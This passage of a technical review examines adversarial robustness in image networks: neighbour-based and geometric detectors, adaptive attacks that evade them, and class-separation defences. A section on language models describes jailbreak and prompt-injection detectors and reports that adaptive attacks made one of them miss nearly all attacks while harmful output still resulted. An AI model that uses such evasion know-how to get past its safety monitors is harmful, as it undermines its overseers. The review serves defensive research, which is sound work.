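### Where the ranking stops being useful

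In an ordinary network, practically every picture is vulnerable at the usual perturbation budget, so even a perfect ranking would only separate pictures that fail at a tiny perturbation from those that fail at a slightly larger one. Ngnawé and colleagues therefore restrict their claim to robust networks. They also warn that margin consistency may disappear as a network approaches neural collapse, because the differences between representations within a class, which carry the information about the boundary, shrink towards zero.

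The evidence also depends on the attack, because FAB's distances are only upper bounds on the input margins. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) notes that attacks of this type only estimate how robustness declines as the budget grows. If FAB overestimates the input margin more on pictures with large logit margins, for example because the gradients there are less informative, the correlation will look too high.

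To check their margin estimates, Ngnawé and colleagues compared robust accuracy under AutoAttack with the share of pictures that were correctly classified and had an estimated margin above 8/255. On average, the two differed by 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100. This is reassuring, but AutoAttack includes FAB, so the two measures aren't fully independent, and the check covers only one perturbation budget.

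Even a correct input margin gives only the distance to the nearest point of the decision boundary. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, studied how close the boundary is in other directions. For 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the label, then repeatedly for the smallest one at right angles to all those already found, for up to 50 directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next. The perturbations became noticeable only after the 50th direction in the ordinary network, and at about the 20th in the adversarially trained one.

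They also sampled random directions between these 50 and usually found the boundary only a little further away, although they had to exclude samples where it lay outside the permitted pixel range. Two pictures with the same input margin may therefore differ in how much of their surroundings is unsafe. Ngnawé and colleagues acknowledge this, and leave open whether an average measure of safety could be estimated from the representation. Paiton and colleagues also found that the training method affected the boundary's distance and curvature much more than the architecture or ordinary accuracy did. Curvature matters because a flatter boundary is one condition under which a margin measured at the picture could predict where the boundary lies.

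All these correlations are for unaltered test pictures. Ngnawé and colleagues also checked adversarial examples produced by FAB, and nearly all had logit margins far below the threshold λ, so they would be flagged as vulnerable. But FAB stops close to the decision boundary, where the margin is necessarily small. PGD often pushes a picture far into the wrong class, and an attacker who knows the threshold could keep going until the wrong label leads by more than λ. Ngnawé and colleagues leave inputs designed to fool the score to future research. A large margin is therefore evidence of safety only for untampered pictures, and recognising tampered ones is a separate problem.

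## Can unusual neighbours reveal a perturbed input?

A detector gives each input a score so a system can reject suspicious inputs or send them to a person. Researchers have based these scores on the labels of a picture's neighbours and the distances to them. Early detectors did well against the attacks their designers tried but badly against later ones, some of which were not designed to evade the detector.

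### A worked example of credibility

Papernot and McDaniel's Deep k-Nearest Neighbors checks a label's count of disagreeing neighbours against the counts for held-out pictures. Suppose that a network has three layers and the method looks up five neighbours at each. For an altered picture of a cat, it finds these:

| Layer | Cats | Dogs | Ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 0 |
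| Third | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 9 | 1 |

Of the 15 neighbours, ten disagree with "cat", six with "dog" and 14 with "ship". Whether six is a lot depends on how many disagreements are normal for this network. Suppose that, of 20 held-out pictures, 12 have no neighbours that disagree with their correct label, four have one, two have three, one has six and one has ten. Two of the 20 have six or more, so the p-value for "dog" is 10%. It is 5% for "cat" and zero for "ship". The method therefore predicts "dog" with a credibility of 10%. A picture whose neighbours all agreed would have a credibility of 100%, and a single disagreement would lower that to 40%.

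The method also reports a "confidence", which is one minus the second-highest p-value, or 95% here. This means only that the other labels have even less support than "dog", so the low credibility is still a warning sign.

Comparing with held-out pictures also limits how many ordinary pictures a threshold rejects. If later pictures resemble the held-out ones, at most about 10% of them will have a p-value below 10% for their correct label. Credibility is the highest p-value of any label, so a 10% credibility threshold rejects at most about 10% of ordinary pictures.

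### Results in 2018

The neighbour vote hardly changed accuracy on unaltered pictures, which went from 99.2% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 90.9% on house numbers. Under attack, the gain depended heavily on the method:

| Attack | MNIST, network / neighbours | House numbers, network / neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.1% / 54.9% | 9.3% / 28.6% |
| Basic iterative method | 0.7% / 16.8% | 4.7% / 17.9% |
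| Carlini-Wagner | 0.7% / 94.4% | 4.7% / 80.5% |

The network did equally badly under the last two attacks. Using the neighbours recovered nearly all the digits perturbed by Carlini-Wagner, which stops just past the decision boundary, but few of those perturbed by the iterative method, which moves inputs further past it.

When the neighbours did not restore the right label, credibility was usually low. Under FGSM and the iterative method, the plain network often gave its wrong labels for attacked traffic signs a probability above 90%, while most of the attacked signs had credibility below 50%. Credibility was also lower for unfamiliar, unattacked pictures. When Papernot and McDaniel showed letters to the digit network, credibility averaged 6%, compared with 33% for softmax probability.

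Papernot and McDaniel also tried an adaptive attack, based on Sabour and colleagues' attack on hidden representations. It succeeded on 19.6% of digits at an L∞ budget of 0.3 and on 70.0% of house numbers at 0.1. Papernot and McDaniel argued that the successful perturbations had made the pictures ambiguous or turned them into pictures of a different digit. If so, the errors would not count against the method.

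### A stronger adaptive test

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, rebuilt the method for MNIST with the same 75 neighbours and 750 held-out digits. They then designed an attack that takes the whole neighbour vote into account. At an L∞ budget of 0.2, it was far more effective than the earlier adaptive attack:

| Test digits | Accuracy of Deep k-Nearest Neighbors | Average credibility |
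|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.83% | 0.66 |
| Papernot and McDaniel's adaptive attack | 88.91% | 0.08, successful attacks only |
| Sitawarin and Wagner's attack | 17.44% | 0.10, successful attacks only |

At a budget of 0.3, accuracy fell to zero. These perturbations generally spread over the whole image without noticeably changing which digit it showed, and the classes in the MNIST training set are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist at both budgets. So neither ambiguous images nor classes that are too close together explain the errors.

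A credibility threshold misses many of the attacks, even though their average credibility is low. When Sitawarin and Wagner set the threshold at 0.1, 28% of the adversarial examples at a budget of 0.2 still passed, as did 43% at 0.3. At the smaller budget, roughly 23% of all test digits would therefore get a wrong label that the detector accepted. The threshold also lowered accuracy on unaltered digits to 91.15%, a loss of 7.7 percentage points, which is close to the limit of about ten derived above.

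These figures probably overstate how well the detector works, because the attack did not try to raise credibility. When Sitawarin and Wagner instead set a fairly large limit on the L2 size of the change, accuracy fell to 0.59% and the average credibility of the successful attacks rose to 0.38. They still consider credibility a better warning than the softmax probability. But the detector already rejects many ordinary pictures on MNIST, and would reject more on house numbers and traffic signs, where more ordinary pictures have low credibility.

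### Local intrinsic dimensionality as a detector

Ma and colleagues proposed LID, the dimension estimated from the distances to a picture's neighbours, mainly to characterise adversarial examples. To show its potential for detection, they computed it at every layer and trained a simple classifier on the values. The training data contained ordinary pictures, attacked pictures, and pictures with random noise of the same size as the attack.

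They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a random attacked picture gets a higher score than a random unattacked one. Guessing gives 50%. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the detector reached 99.24% on MNIST, 98.94% on CIFAR-10 and 97.60% on house numbers. A detector that combined two older scores reached 90.66% to 95.35%. When trained only on FGSM examples, the detector still reached 93.32% against Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-10, which suggested that different attacks leave a similar trace.

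Ma and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, which failed on at least 95.7% of pictures. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attribute this to the attack's search getting stuck. The attack had no limit on the size of the perturbation, so in principle it could have turned any picture into an ordinary picture of another class, and its failures must therefore be due to a flaw in the attack.

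Athalye and colleagues evaded the detector without designing an attack on it. They made adversarial examples for the undefended network, aiming only for wrong labels with high confidence. With perturbations limited to 0.015, about half the usual limit, the network's accuracy fell to 2%. The detector passed 97% of these examples as ordinary, compared with 98% of unaltered pictures. Athalye's team questions whether a high LID is a property of adversarial examples in general or a by-product of certain attacks.

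Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, tested whether the detector could learn to recognise high-confidence examples if its training data included them. They trained and tested it on the same attack at the same confidence setting, which is how large a lead in score the attack seeks for the wrong class.

| Lead sought by Carlini-Wagner | Detected, MNIST | Detected, CIFAR-10 | AUC, CIFAR-10 |
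|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.56% | 89.17% | 99.05% |
| 10 | 53.83% | 65.35% | 93.87% |
| 20 | 36.79% | 43.18% | 83.24% |
| 40 | 48.89% | 40.38% | 82.87% |

Detection was worse when the detector was trained on all confidence settings together, staying below 45% for every attack. Even with no lead, the detector caught only 43% of CIFAR-10 examples from one of the two settings of an attack that also limits the L1 norm. The table also shows why AUC can mislead. A detector with an AUC of 83% can miss most attacks at the threshold in use, because AUC averages over all thresholds, including those that flag a large share of ordinary pictures.

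Confidence may matter because the mixed neighbours that Ma and colleagues expected to raise the LID are typical of a picture near a boundary. A picture deep inside the wrong class may have neighbours from that class alone, at normal distances. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Ma and colleagues detected an iterative attack almost perfectly (AUC 99.78% on CIFAR-10), even though it continues well past the boundary. Perhaps that attack overshoots the ordinary pictures of the wrong class, but their results don't establish this.

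Lu and colleagues also tested examples made on a different network, as an attacker without access to the target would have to. With the L1 attack at its highest confidence on MNIST, the target network labelled fewer than 2% of the digits correctly and the detector caught 31%, so about two-thirds of the digits were mislabelled and undetected. Detection was even lower on CIFAR-10, at 18% for the most confident Carlini-Wagner examples, but the network still labelled 84% of those pictures correctly, so most of the undetected ones did not fool it.

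### Why a detector can be fragile too

A score computed from hidden representations depends on the pixels through the same layers that turn a small change in the input into a large change in the representation. To avoid detection, an attacker must produce both a wrong label and an ordinary score, but being able to adjust thousands of pixel values leaves plenty of freedom to do both.

A linear approximation shows how much the second condition costs. Let m be the lead of the correct class, a the direction in pixel space that reduces this lead fastest, scaled by the rate of reduction, and b the direction that raises the detector's score fastest. A small perturbation δ changes the label if a · δ > m, and leaves the score unchanged if b · δ = 0. If ρ is the cosine of the angle between a and b, meeting both conditions takes an L2 perturbation longer than meeting the first alone by a factor of

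1 / √(1 − ρ²).

The factor is 1.15 for ρ = 0.5 and only 2.3 for ρ = 0.9. The detector makes an attack much harder only if almost every way of changing the label also raises the score. Real networks and detectors are not linear, so this is a rough guide. The attacker also has some slack, because the score only has to stay below the threshold.

Neighbour counts change in steps, so their gradient is zero almost everywhere. This gradient masking can make a detector look more robust than it is.

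Sitawarin and Wagner's results suggest that the network's layers make neighbours easier to change. Their L2 attack reduced the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour vote on raw MNIST pixels to 9.89%, and the successful perturbations had an average length of 6.57. It reduced the accuracy of Deep k-Nearest Neighbors to 0%, with an average perturbation length of 2.16. These perturbations may not be the smallest possible, but the threefold difference in length is large.

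More recently, *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) tested a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a representation lies from a class centre relative to the spread of the data in each direction. The paper studied large, visible changes that make a picture unrecognisable to people but leave the classifier's label unchanged. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the detector flagged all such pictures. After Borji adapted the attack to the detector, it flagged none, and at least 99% of the pictures kept their label. A second detector fitted to different data failed in the same way, so an attacker wouldn't need to know the detector's exact parameters. A neighbour-based detector using cosine similarity flagged none of the pictures, even those from the unadapted attack.

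The label of these pictures doesn't change, so they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. But the experiment shows that an attacker can control the distance to a class without giving up the original aim. The same Mahalanobis detector flagged 98% of ordinary PGD examples, so it would have looked excellent if tested only on those.

### Detection is almost as hard as classification

Detection is unlikely to be much easier than robust classification, so a better score alone will probably not solve it. A detector is robust for a picture x at budget ε if it accepts x with the right label and, for every perturbed version within ε, either rejects it or labels it correctly. Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that any such detector can be used to build a classifier that is robust for x at ε/2.

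Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε/2, to x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier uses the detector's label, which is right by assumption. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches for an input within ε/2 of x̂ that the detector accepts, and uses that input's label. The search always succeeds, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Any input it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector's label for it must be right.

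The same idea underlies error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects any input that lies within ε/2 of an input that the classifier labels differently. It therefore also rejects the ordinary pictures on which the classifier isn't robust.

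Nobody could run these searches exactly on a large network, so the theorem doesn't provide a practical defence. Tramèr instead uses the theorem to check whether published claims are plausible. The construction needs no extra training data, and a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computation does. If a detector's results imply a more robust classifier than any yet built, they therefore deserve as much scrutiny as a claim to have built one. This argument is weaker than the theorem, because unlimited computation at test time might help.

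Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. If Ma and colleagues' LID results on MNIST held against all attacks, they would amount to at least 99% robust accuracy with detection at an L2 budget of 4.2. That would imply a classifier with 99% robust accuracy at 2.1, where the best known figure was 72%. A 2018 Mahalanobis detector by Kimin Lee and others implied at least 81% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 10/255, which would be a record today even at the smaller budget of 8/255.

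Tramèr had to treat results on fixed attacks as worst-case results, though few of the original papers had shown that they were. He attributes the implausible figures mainly to this gap, since most of the papers had not tried adaptive attacks and some of the others had used weak ones. Weak attacks can't inflate the results of methods with mathematical guarantees, and the theorem's factor of two fits those results well. One detector guaranteed 37% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and one classifier guaranteed 39% at 4/255.

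### Detectors of 2025 and 2026

Newer detection methods have been tested unevenly. *GradID* (2025) measures the intrinsic dimension of the gradients of the loss with respect to the network's weights. It predicts a lower dimension for adversarial examples, whereas Ma and colleagues found a higher one in the representations. *GraphRectify* (2026) addresses the problem that a detector built on one network's representations doesn't automatically work on another's. It also states that evaluations must include attacks that account for the detector.

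*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) did include such attacks. For models like CLIP, Vashagh and Razavi-Far compare an image with general text prompts and train a small classifier on the pattern of responses. In their main comparison, this classifier outperformed detectors that use the geometry of the representations. They describe the pattern as a useful complementary signal, a more modest claim than most of the 2018 papers made.

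Neighbour searches can also help detect attacks on models that generate text. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse, and a prompt injection is an instruction, often hidden in outside material, that overrides the intended one. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) detects both in models that take text and images. At each layer in a chosen range, it finds the three to 11 training inputs nearest to the new input and computes the share that are malicious. It then averages these shares over the layers to get a score. The method is similar to Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, but its only labels are "malicious" and "harmless", and it uses a threshold chosen on validation data instead of p-values.

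They tested it on fixed collections of attacks that nobody had written to evade the neighbour search. With Microsoft's Phi-3.5 as the underlying model, it caught all 646 visual attacks but also flagged 11% of harmless visual inputs, although they had chosen the threshold to keep false alarms to at most 0.1% on the validation data. It also missed 39% of the text jailbreaks. With Google's Gemma 3, it missed all 140 visual injections from one source, all of which it had caught with Phi-3.5. The neighbours can evidently become uninformative when only the model or the source of the prompts changes, even if no attacker adapts.

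HiddenDetect, a related detector that compares a model's hidden states with a fixed reference vector instead of searching for neighbours, did worse in an adaptive test. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that attacks designed against HiddenDetect reduced its detection rate to nearly zero, while 81% of the attacks on Llama 2 and 90% of those on Vicuna still produced harmful output.

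## Do networks with better separated classes resist perturbations better?

Class geometry is a poor way to detect attacks when the attacker can adjust it, but it might still help in comparing or designing networks. The further apart a network's classes lie, relative to their spread, the harder it should be to push a picture from one class into another. Su and colleagues' TRADES networks are a counterexample, since they resisted attacks even though their classes stayed comparatively spread out. But one counterexample doesn't rule out a general tendency. Evidence on whether there is one comes from comparing separation and robustness across networks, and from increasing separation on purpose and measuring the effect on robustness.

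### Manifold capacity

Manifold capacity measures how easily a linear rule can separate the class clouds at one layer. In a layer with N dimensions and P classes, each class is randomly labelled plus or minus, so cats and ships might be plus while dogs and trucks are minus. The split is separable if a flat surface can have all the plus clouds on one side and all the minus clouds on the other. The share of separable splits rises as N grows relative to P, and the capacity is the value of P/N at which that share is half. At a capacity of 0.1, separating 50 classes in this way takes about 500 dimensions.

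*Neural population geometry* (2021), a review, credits Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky with extending this theory in 2018 from single points to whole clouds. Only the parts of a cloud that constrain the separating surface matter. Their typical distance from the class centre, relative to the centre's distance from the origin, is the manifold radius R. The number of directions in which they spread is the manifold dimension D. Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, combine the two into a width, κ = R√D. If the class centres lie in random positions, the capacity α is roughly given by

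1/α = (1 + κ²) Φ(κ) + κ φ(κ),

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(κ) the area under it to the left of κ. A class that has shrunk to a point has a width of zero and a capacity of 2. The capacity falls to 0.52 at a width of 1, 0.20 at a width of 2 and 0.10 at a width of 3. Halving the radius allows four times as many dimensions at the same capacity.

Scaling all the representations by the same factor doesn't change the capacity, so capacity can be compared across networks, unlike raw feature distances. But capacity computed on unperturbed images doesn't measure how far a change in the pixels moves a representation.

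### Capacity in four versions of ResNet-50

Dapello and colleagues compared four versions of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, all trained on ImageNet. One had ordinary training and one had adversarial training at an L∞ budget of 4/255. In the other two, they replaced the first layers with fixed filters modelled on the primate visual cortex, followed by random noise. These two noisy networks had no adversarial training but resisted weak attacks better than the ordinary network.

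Each network processed 50 pictures from each of 50 classes, either unaltered or after 64 steps of PGD at strengths of 1/1020 or 1/255. Capacity in the last hidden layer closely tracked accuracy across networks and attack strengths. As the attack grew stronger, the class clouds widened fastest in the ordinary network, more slowly in the noisy ones and slowest in the adversarially trained one. The directions of the class centres also became more alike.

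This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because they measured capacity on the attacked pictures. An attack that moves cat pictures into the dog region also makes the cat and dog clouds overlap, which lowers both capacity and accuracy. Capacity measured this way is therefore partly another measure of accuracy under attack. The correlation confirms that the damage shows up in the last hidden layer, but one would have to attack a network to measure this capacity.

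A real prediction of resistance to perturbations would use capacity measured on unaltered pictures, and that might well rank the networks in the wrong order. If capacity tracks accuracy on those pictures too, an ordinary network should have higher capacity than an adversarially trained one, which is usually less accurate on them. Also, when Dapello and colleagues measured the capacity of the noisy networks, they didn't average the attack's gradients over several samples of the noise, as they did when measuring accuracy, so the attack was probably weaker.

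A second experiment perturbed each of 100 pictures 50 times within a budget of 8/255, using FGSM from random starting points, and measured the width of the cloud formed by each picture's perturbed versions at every layer. Adversarial training kept the cloud about equally wide from layer to layer, while in the ordinary network it grew. The cloud's growth is closer to the cause of robustness than class capacity is, because it measures how much the layers amplify permitted changes.

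The cloud also grew in the noisy networks, so they must resist attacks in another way. Their noise turns even an unaltered picture into a cloud of representations. Dapello and colleagues found that the representations of weakly perturbed versions of a picture overlapped with this cloud, so later layers had already learned to handle similar variation.

They also varied the amount of noise in a smaller CIFAR-10 network. More noise widened the class clouds, lowered their capacity and reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures. Accuracy under attack was highest at an intermediate level of noise, so up to that level the network became more robust while its classes became less separable. They found a similar optimum in networks that recognise spoken words.

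### Larger gaps within a network and between networks

Greater separation can also predict greater robustness within a network but lower robustness when networks are compared. In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) compared the logit margins of ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks. They tested both with the two refined versions of PGD from AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network correctly labelled 94.5% of unaltered pictures and 0.00% of attacked ones, compared with 74.0% and 41.5% for the adversarially trained network.

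The adversarially trained network had much smaller logit margins than the ordinary network, many of them near zero. Yet within the adversarially trained network, pictures with larger margins resisted the attack more often. Enlarging all of a network's margins would make it more like the ordinary network, even though the second result alone might suggest that this would make it robust.

Seguin and colleagues also trained new networks to copy the robust network's scores on unaltered pictures. The copies gained some of its robustness, but shuffling or averaging the scores of the less likely classes reduced that gain and sometimes removed it. A robust network's scores evidently contain useful information about which wrong classes a picture resembles. A method that pushes all other classes equally far away could destroy this information.

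*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) gives another reason not to separate classes as far as possible. During long adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often peaks and then falls. The paper finds that networks lose features shared by several classes during this decline, and argues that losing them is a key factor in it. Wheels, for example, don't help a network tell a car from a truck, but they do help it rule out a frog.

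Compact groups aren't necessarily safer either. Jamroż and Kurdziel (2023), in *Neural Representations Reveal Distinct Modes of Class Fitting in Residual Convolutional Networks*, modelled the representations of each class as a mixture of Gaussians. In ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, some classes formed one diffuse cloud, while others apparently formed several tight, separate clumps. The clumped classes were no more compact overall than the diffuse ones, as measured by the average distance between their members.

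Jamroż and Kurdziel compared robustness using randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a vote. It gives a radius within which the vote will, with high probability, stay the same. The radius was smaller for the clumped classes. They suggest that a small perturbation can push a picture out of its clump. But networks also memorised more of the training pictures in these classes and labelled held-out pictures less accurately, so the classes may simply be harder. The radius also applies only to the vote and doesn't describe the network's answer to a single picture.

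Correlations between geometry and robustness can also arise because both change during training. In *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hazratian and Zia (2026) saved networks repeatedly during training and linked nearby pictures within each class into a graph. One measure of the graph's complexity had a rank correlation of −0.88 with accuracy on new or damaged pictures. The average length of the representations, which doesn't involve neighbours, had a slightly stronger correlation of −0.91. They didn't test adversarial attacks, so the result doesn't cover the worst-case changes an attacker would choose.

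### Training one layer at a time

Changing the separation directly gets around some of these problems. Ren, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, train a network one layer at a time, freezing each layer before starting on the next. Each layer minimises

β · L + | d_between / d_within − α |,

where L is the ordinary classification loss through a fixed random head, and β sets its weight. The two distances are the average squared distances between representations from different classes and from the same class. Here α is the target for their ratio.

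They used a network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units on MNIST and on a small greyscale version of CIFAR-10. It kept higher accuracy under FGSM and Gaussian noise than an ordinarily trained network of the same shape, and its deeper layers were the most robust.

The loss penalises a separation ratio above the target as much as one below it. For one MNIST network, the targets were 1.8, 1.05 and 2.62 in successive layers. At 1.05, pictures from different classes are hardly further apart than pictures from the same class, whereas in a fully collapsed network the ratio grows without limit. So even if the method improves robustness, it may do so by controlling separation rather than maximising it. The layer-by-layer training could also be responsible, since the comparison network lacked both that and the distance term.

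The attacks were too weak to settle whether there was a real gain. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that making an ordinarily trained network larger improved its resistance to one-step attacks, and that training on FGSM examples with large perturbation budgets didn't make networks robust. A checklist by Carlini and others, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* summarises, calls for adaptive attacks, several kinds of attack and a check that each has converged. FGSM takes only one step, so it can't converge. Ren and colleagues' network also uses a non-linear function that flattens out for large inputs, which can shrink the gradient FGSM relies on.

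### A separate block of units for each class

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)*, give each class its own block of units in the last hidden layer and test this layout with a stronger attack. With 512 units and 100 classes, each class gets five units and the remaining 12 belong to none. During training, they penalise a picture of class y for any activity outside its own block:

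L + λ · (average of h_j² over all units j outside the block of y).

With λ = 3, this raised the Fisher ratio, which is the spread between class centres divided by the spread within classes, from 0.77 to 2.44 on CIFAR-100.

They then attacked networks trained on 100 classes of ImageNet:

| Perturbation | Result compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Higher accuracy |
| FGSM, up to 8/255 | Higher accuracy |
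| PGD, 20 steps at 8/255 | About the same accuracy |

The advantage disappeared under the only multi-step attack tested. Samanta and colleagues conclude that the new geometry doesn't change the network's local curvature in a way that helps it resist such attacks.

Even the gains against weaker perturbations are hard to interpret, because some of the advantage under Gaussian noise and FGSM may come from higher accuracy on unaltered pictures. For these tests, 40% of the training pictures were given random labels. At that level of label noise, a linear classifier on the new representations labelled 80.52% of unaltered pictures correctly, against 76.20% for ordinary training.

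Their robustness theorem is consistent with the PGD result. It assumes that each class's weights and representations stay in its own block, and it guarantees a radius equal to the feature margin. This radius protects against pixel changes only if the layers below limit how much they stretch those changes, and the penalty doesn't enforce such a limit.

The layout also does little to separate the classes by angle. Centres in separate blocks are at right angles, while neural collapse would put 100 centres 90.6 degrees apart. Aligning the classes with particular units makes the representation easier to interpret, but rotating the whole space would undo this alignment without changing any straight-line distances.

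### Separation combined with adversarial training

A more promising approach is to add separation to adversarial training, which already works. In *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training*, Singh, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025) perturb each training picture with PGD and find the picture of another class with the nearest score vector. They then aim to remove whatever the two score vectors have in common before computing the loss. They report gains in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and results competitive with leading adversarial training methods.

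Their formula does something different from what they describe, however. For a picture with scores z and a neighbour with scores z*, it is

z̃ = z − λ (z · z*) / ‖z‖² · z.

Removing the shared part requires subtracting a multiple of z*. This formula subtracts a multiple of z itself, so it only rescales the scores, and no label changes as long as the scaling factor is positive. Singh and colleagues prove that the correction lowers the head's stretching factor, but it lowers the logit margin in the same proportion, so the guaranteed radius does not change.

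The rescaling can still affect training. A picture whose scores resemble its neighbour's gets smaller scores, which raises the loss if the network classifies it correctly and so gives it more weight in training. If the paper's code follows the formula, this extra weight may explain the gains.

The paper's motivating example is also weak. It takes an FGSM-trained network's representations of ten handwritten digits, reduced to two dimensions, and finds each digit's ten nearest neighbours from other classes. Most of a digit's neighbours came from a single other class, such as 8 for a 5. This identifies the closest competing class, but it can't show that the digit lies among the wrong class, because the search excluded the digit's own class.

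### Do geometry and accuracy rank defences in opposite ways?

Ismalej and colleagues argue that measures of geometry and accuracy can rank the same defences in opposite ways. If so, geometry either measures something that accuracy misses or is misleading. But their own figures suggest that the rankings differ simply because they compared the networks under different attacks.

They trained 48 small networks on 1,000 MNIST digits each. Three had ordinary training. The other 45 had adversarial training with one of three attacks, at one of five budgets, with three random starts for each combination. All three attacks take one step. One is FGSM, and the other two add a multiple of the gradient g of the loss:

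- The L2 attack adds ε · g / ‖g‖₂.
- The L∞ attack adds ε · g / ‖g‖∞.

The L∞-trained networks lost the least accuracy when each network was tested against the attack it had trained on. But averaged over all three attacks, they had the largest normalised displacement and the lowest neighbour recovery at the three highest budgets. At the highest budget, the displacement was 0.233 and only 30% of perturbed digits still had their clean version among their ten nearest neighbours.

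The accuracy figures in this comparison come from each network's own attack, while the geometric figures are averages over all the attacks. The table shows the accuracy lost for every combination at the highest budget, as a fraction of all test digits. The last column averages the previous three.

| Training | Under FGSM | Under L2 | Under L∞ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.856 | 0.801 | 0.380 | 0.679 |
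| FGSM | 0.326 | 0.470 | 0.102 | 0.299 |
| L2 | 0.412 | 0.398 | 0.139 | 0.316 |
| L∞ | 0.721 | 0.666 | 0.173 | 0.520 |

When accuracy is averaged over the same attacks, the defences rank in the same order as they do by displacement, with FGSM training best, L2 training next and L∞ training worst. The order is the same at the next two lower budgets.

The networks also rank in the same order by accuracy loss and by displacement when they all face the same attack. Under FGSM at the highest budget, the ordinary network lost 0.856 of its accuracy, the L∞-trained one 0.721 and the FGSM-trained one 0.326. Their displacements were 0.414, 0.300 and 0.206, respectively.

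The disagreement also disappears when both measures use each network's own attack. The L∞-trained network then lost less accuracy than the FGSM-trained one (0.173 versus 0.326), and its representations moved less (0.133 versus 0.206).

The sizes of the two measures don't match as well as their rankings do. Compared with ordinary training, L∞ training reduced displacement under FGSM by 28% but the loss of accuracy by only 16%. Ismalej and colleagues rightly point out that the two benefits aren't proportional. They needn't be, because displacement doesn't depend on where the boundary is.

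### Equal budgets, unequal perturbations

The L∞-trained networks did well on their own attack because that attack was weak. FGSM changes every pixel by the full ε wherever the gradient isn't zero. The L∞ attack changes only the pixel with the largest gradient by that much, and the others in proportion to their own gradients. If the loss were linear in the pixels, the two attacks would raise it by

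ε · Σ |g_i| for FGSM, and ε · Σ g_i² / max |g_i| for the L∞ attack.

The second amount can never exceed the first, and it is much smaller when most gradients are far below the largest. FGSM is therefore the better one-step attack within an L∞ budget. Ismalej and colleagues measured the average size of the perturbations they actually applied at the highest budget:

| Attack | Nominal budget | Straight-line size (L2) | Sum of changes (L1) | Largest change (L∞) |
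|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.125 | 2.63 | 55.8 | 0.126 |
| L2 | 2.0 | 1.50 | 22.9 | 0.269 |
| L∞ | 0.125 | 0.64 | 9.9 | 0.114 |

FGSM and the L∞ attack had the same nominal budget, but the FGSM perturbations were four times as long as those of the L∞ attack. The actual sizes were below the nominal budget partly because black pixels can't get any darker.

The L2 and L∞ attacks also move each digit in the same direction, since both add a multiple of g. Their perturbations differ only in length, and the L∞ ones were less than half as long on average. So L∞ training was much like L2 training with a smaller budget, which would explain why it gave less protection against a shared attack.

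Ismalej and colleagues acknowledge that using the same nominal budget made some tests harder than others, and propose matching the actual perturbation sizes in future. They see this problem as a reason to favour geometric measures, which they averaged over all the attacks, but one can average accuracy in the same way.

Matching the attacks' Euclidean length wouldn't make them equally strong either. FGSM at 8/255 had an average length of 0.67, close to the 0.64 of the L∞ attack at its highest budget. The ordinary network lost 0.232 of its accuracy under FGSM and 0.380 under the L∞ attack, because the gradient is the most damaging direction for a given length, at least for small steps.

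Another weakness of the displacements is that they come from a three-dimensional M-PHATE projection, which preserved far fewer neighbours than the layer's 64 dimensions. To make the projection, Ismalej and colleagues linked each clean digit to its perturbed version with a weight of exp(−(d/σ)²), where d is the distance between the two and σ is the average of these distances. A digit that moves by the average amount therefore gets a weight of 0.37 whether the attack was weak or strong, so the projection partly hides differences in attack strength. Where the networks can be compared directly in the full space, their order is the same. At a budget of 16/255, with each network facing its own attack, the displacement there was 0.072 for L∞ training and 0.145 for FGSM training.

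One-step attacks also cannot establish which network is the most robust, because a network trained on FGSM can learn to resist that single step and still fail under PGD. The FGSM-trained networks showed a possible sign of this at the highest budget, where their accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 85.9%, from 90.7% at the next lower budget. Testing with PGD might therefore change how the defences rank by accuracy, displacement or both.
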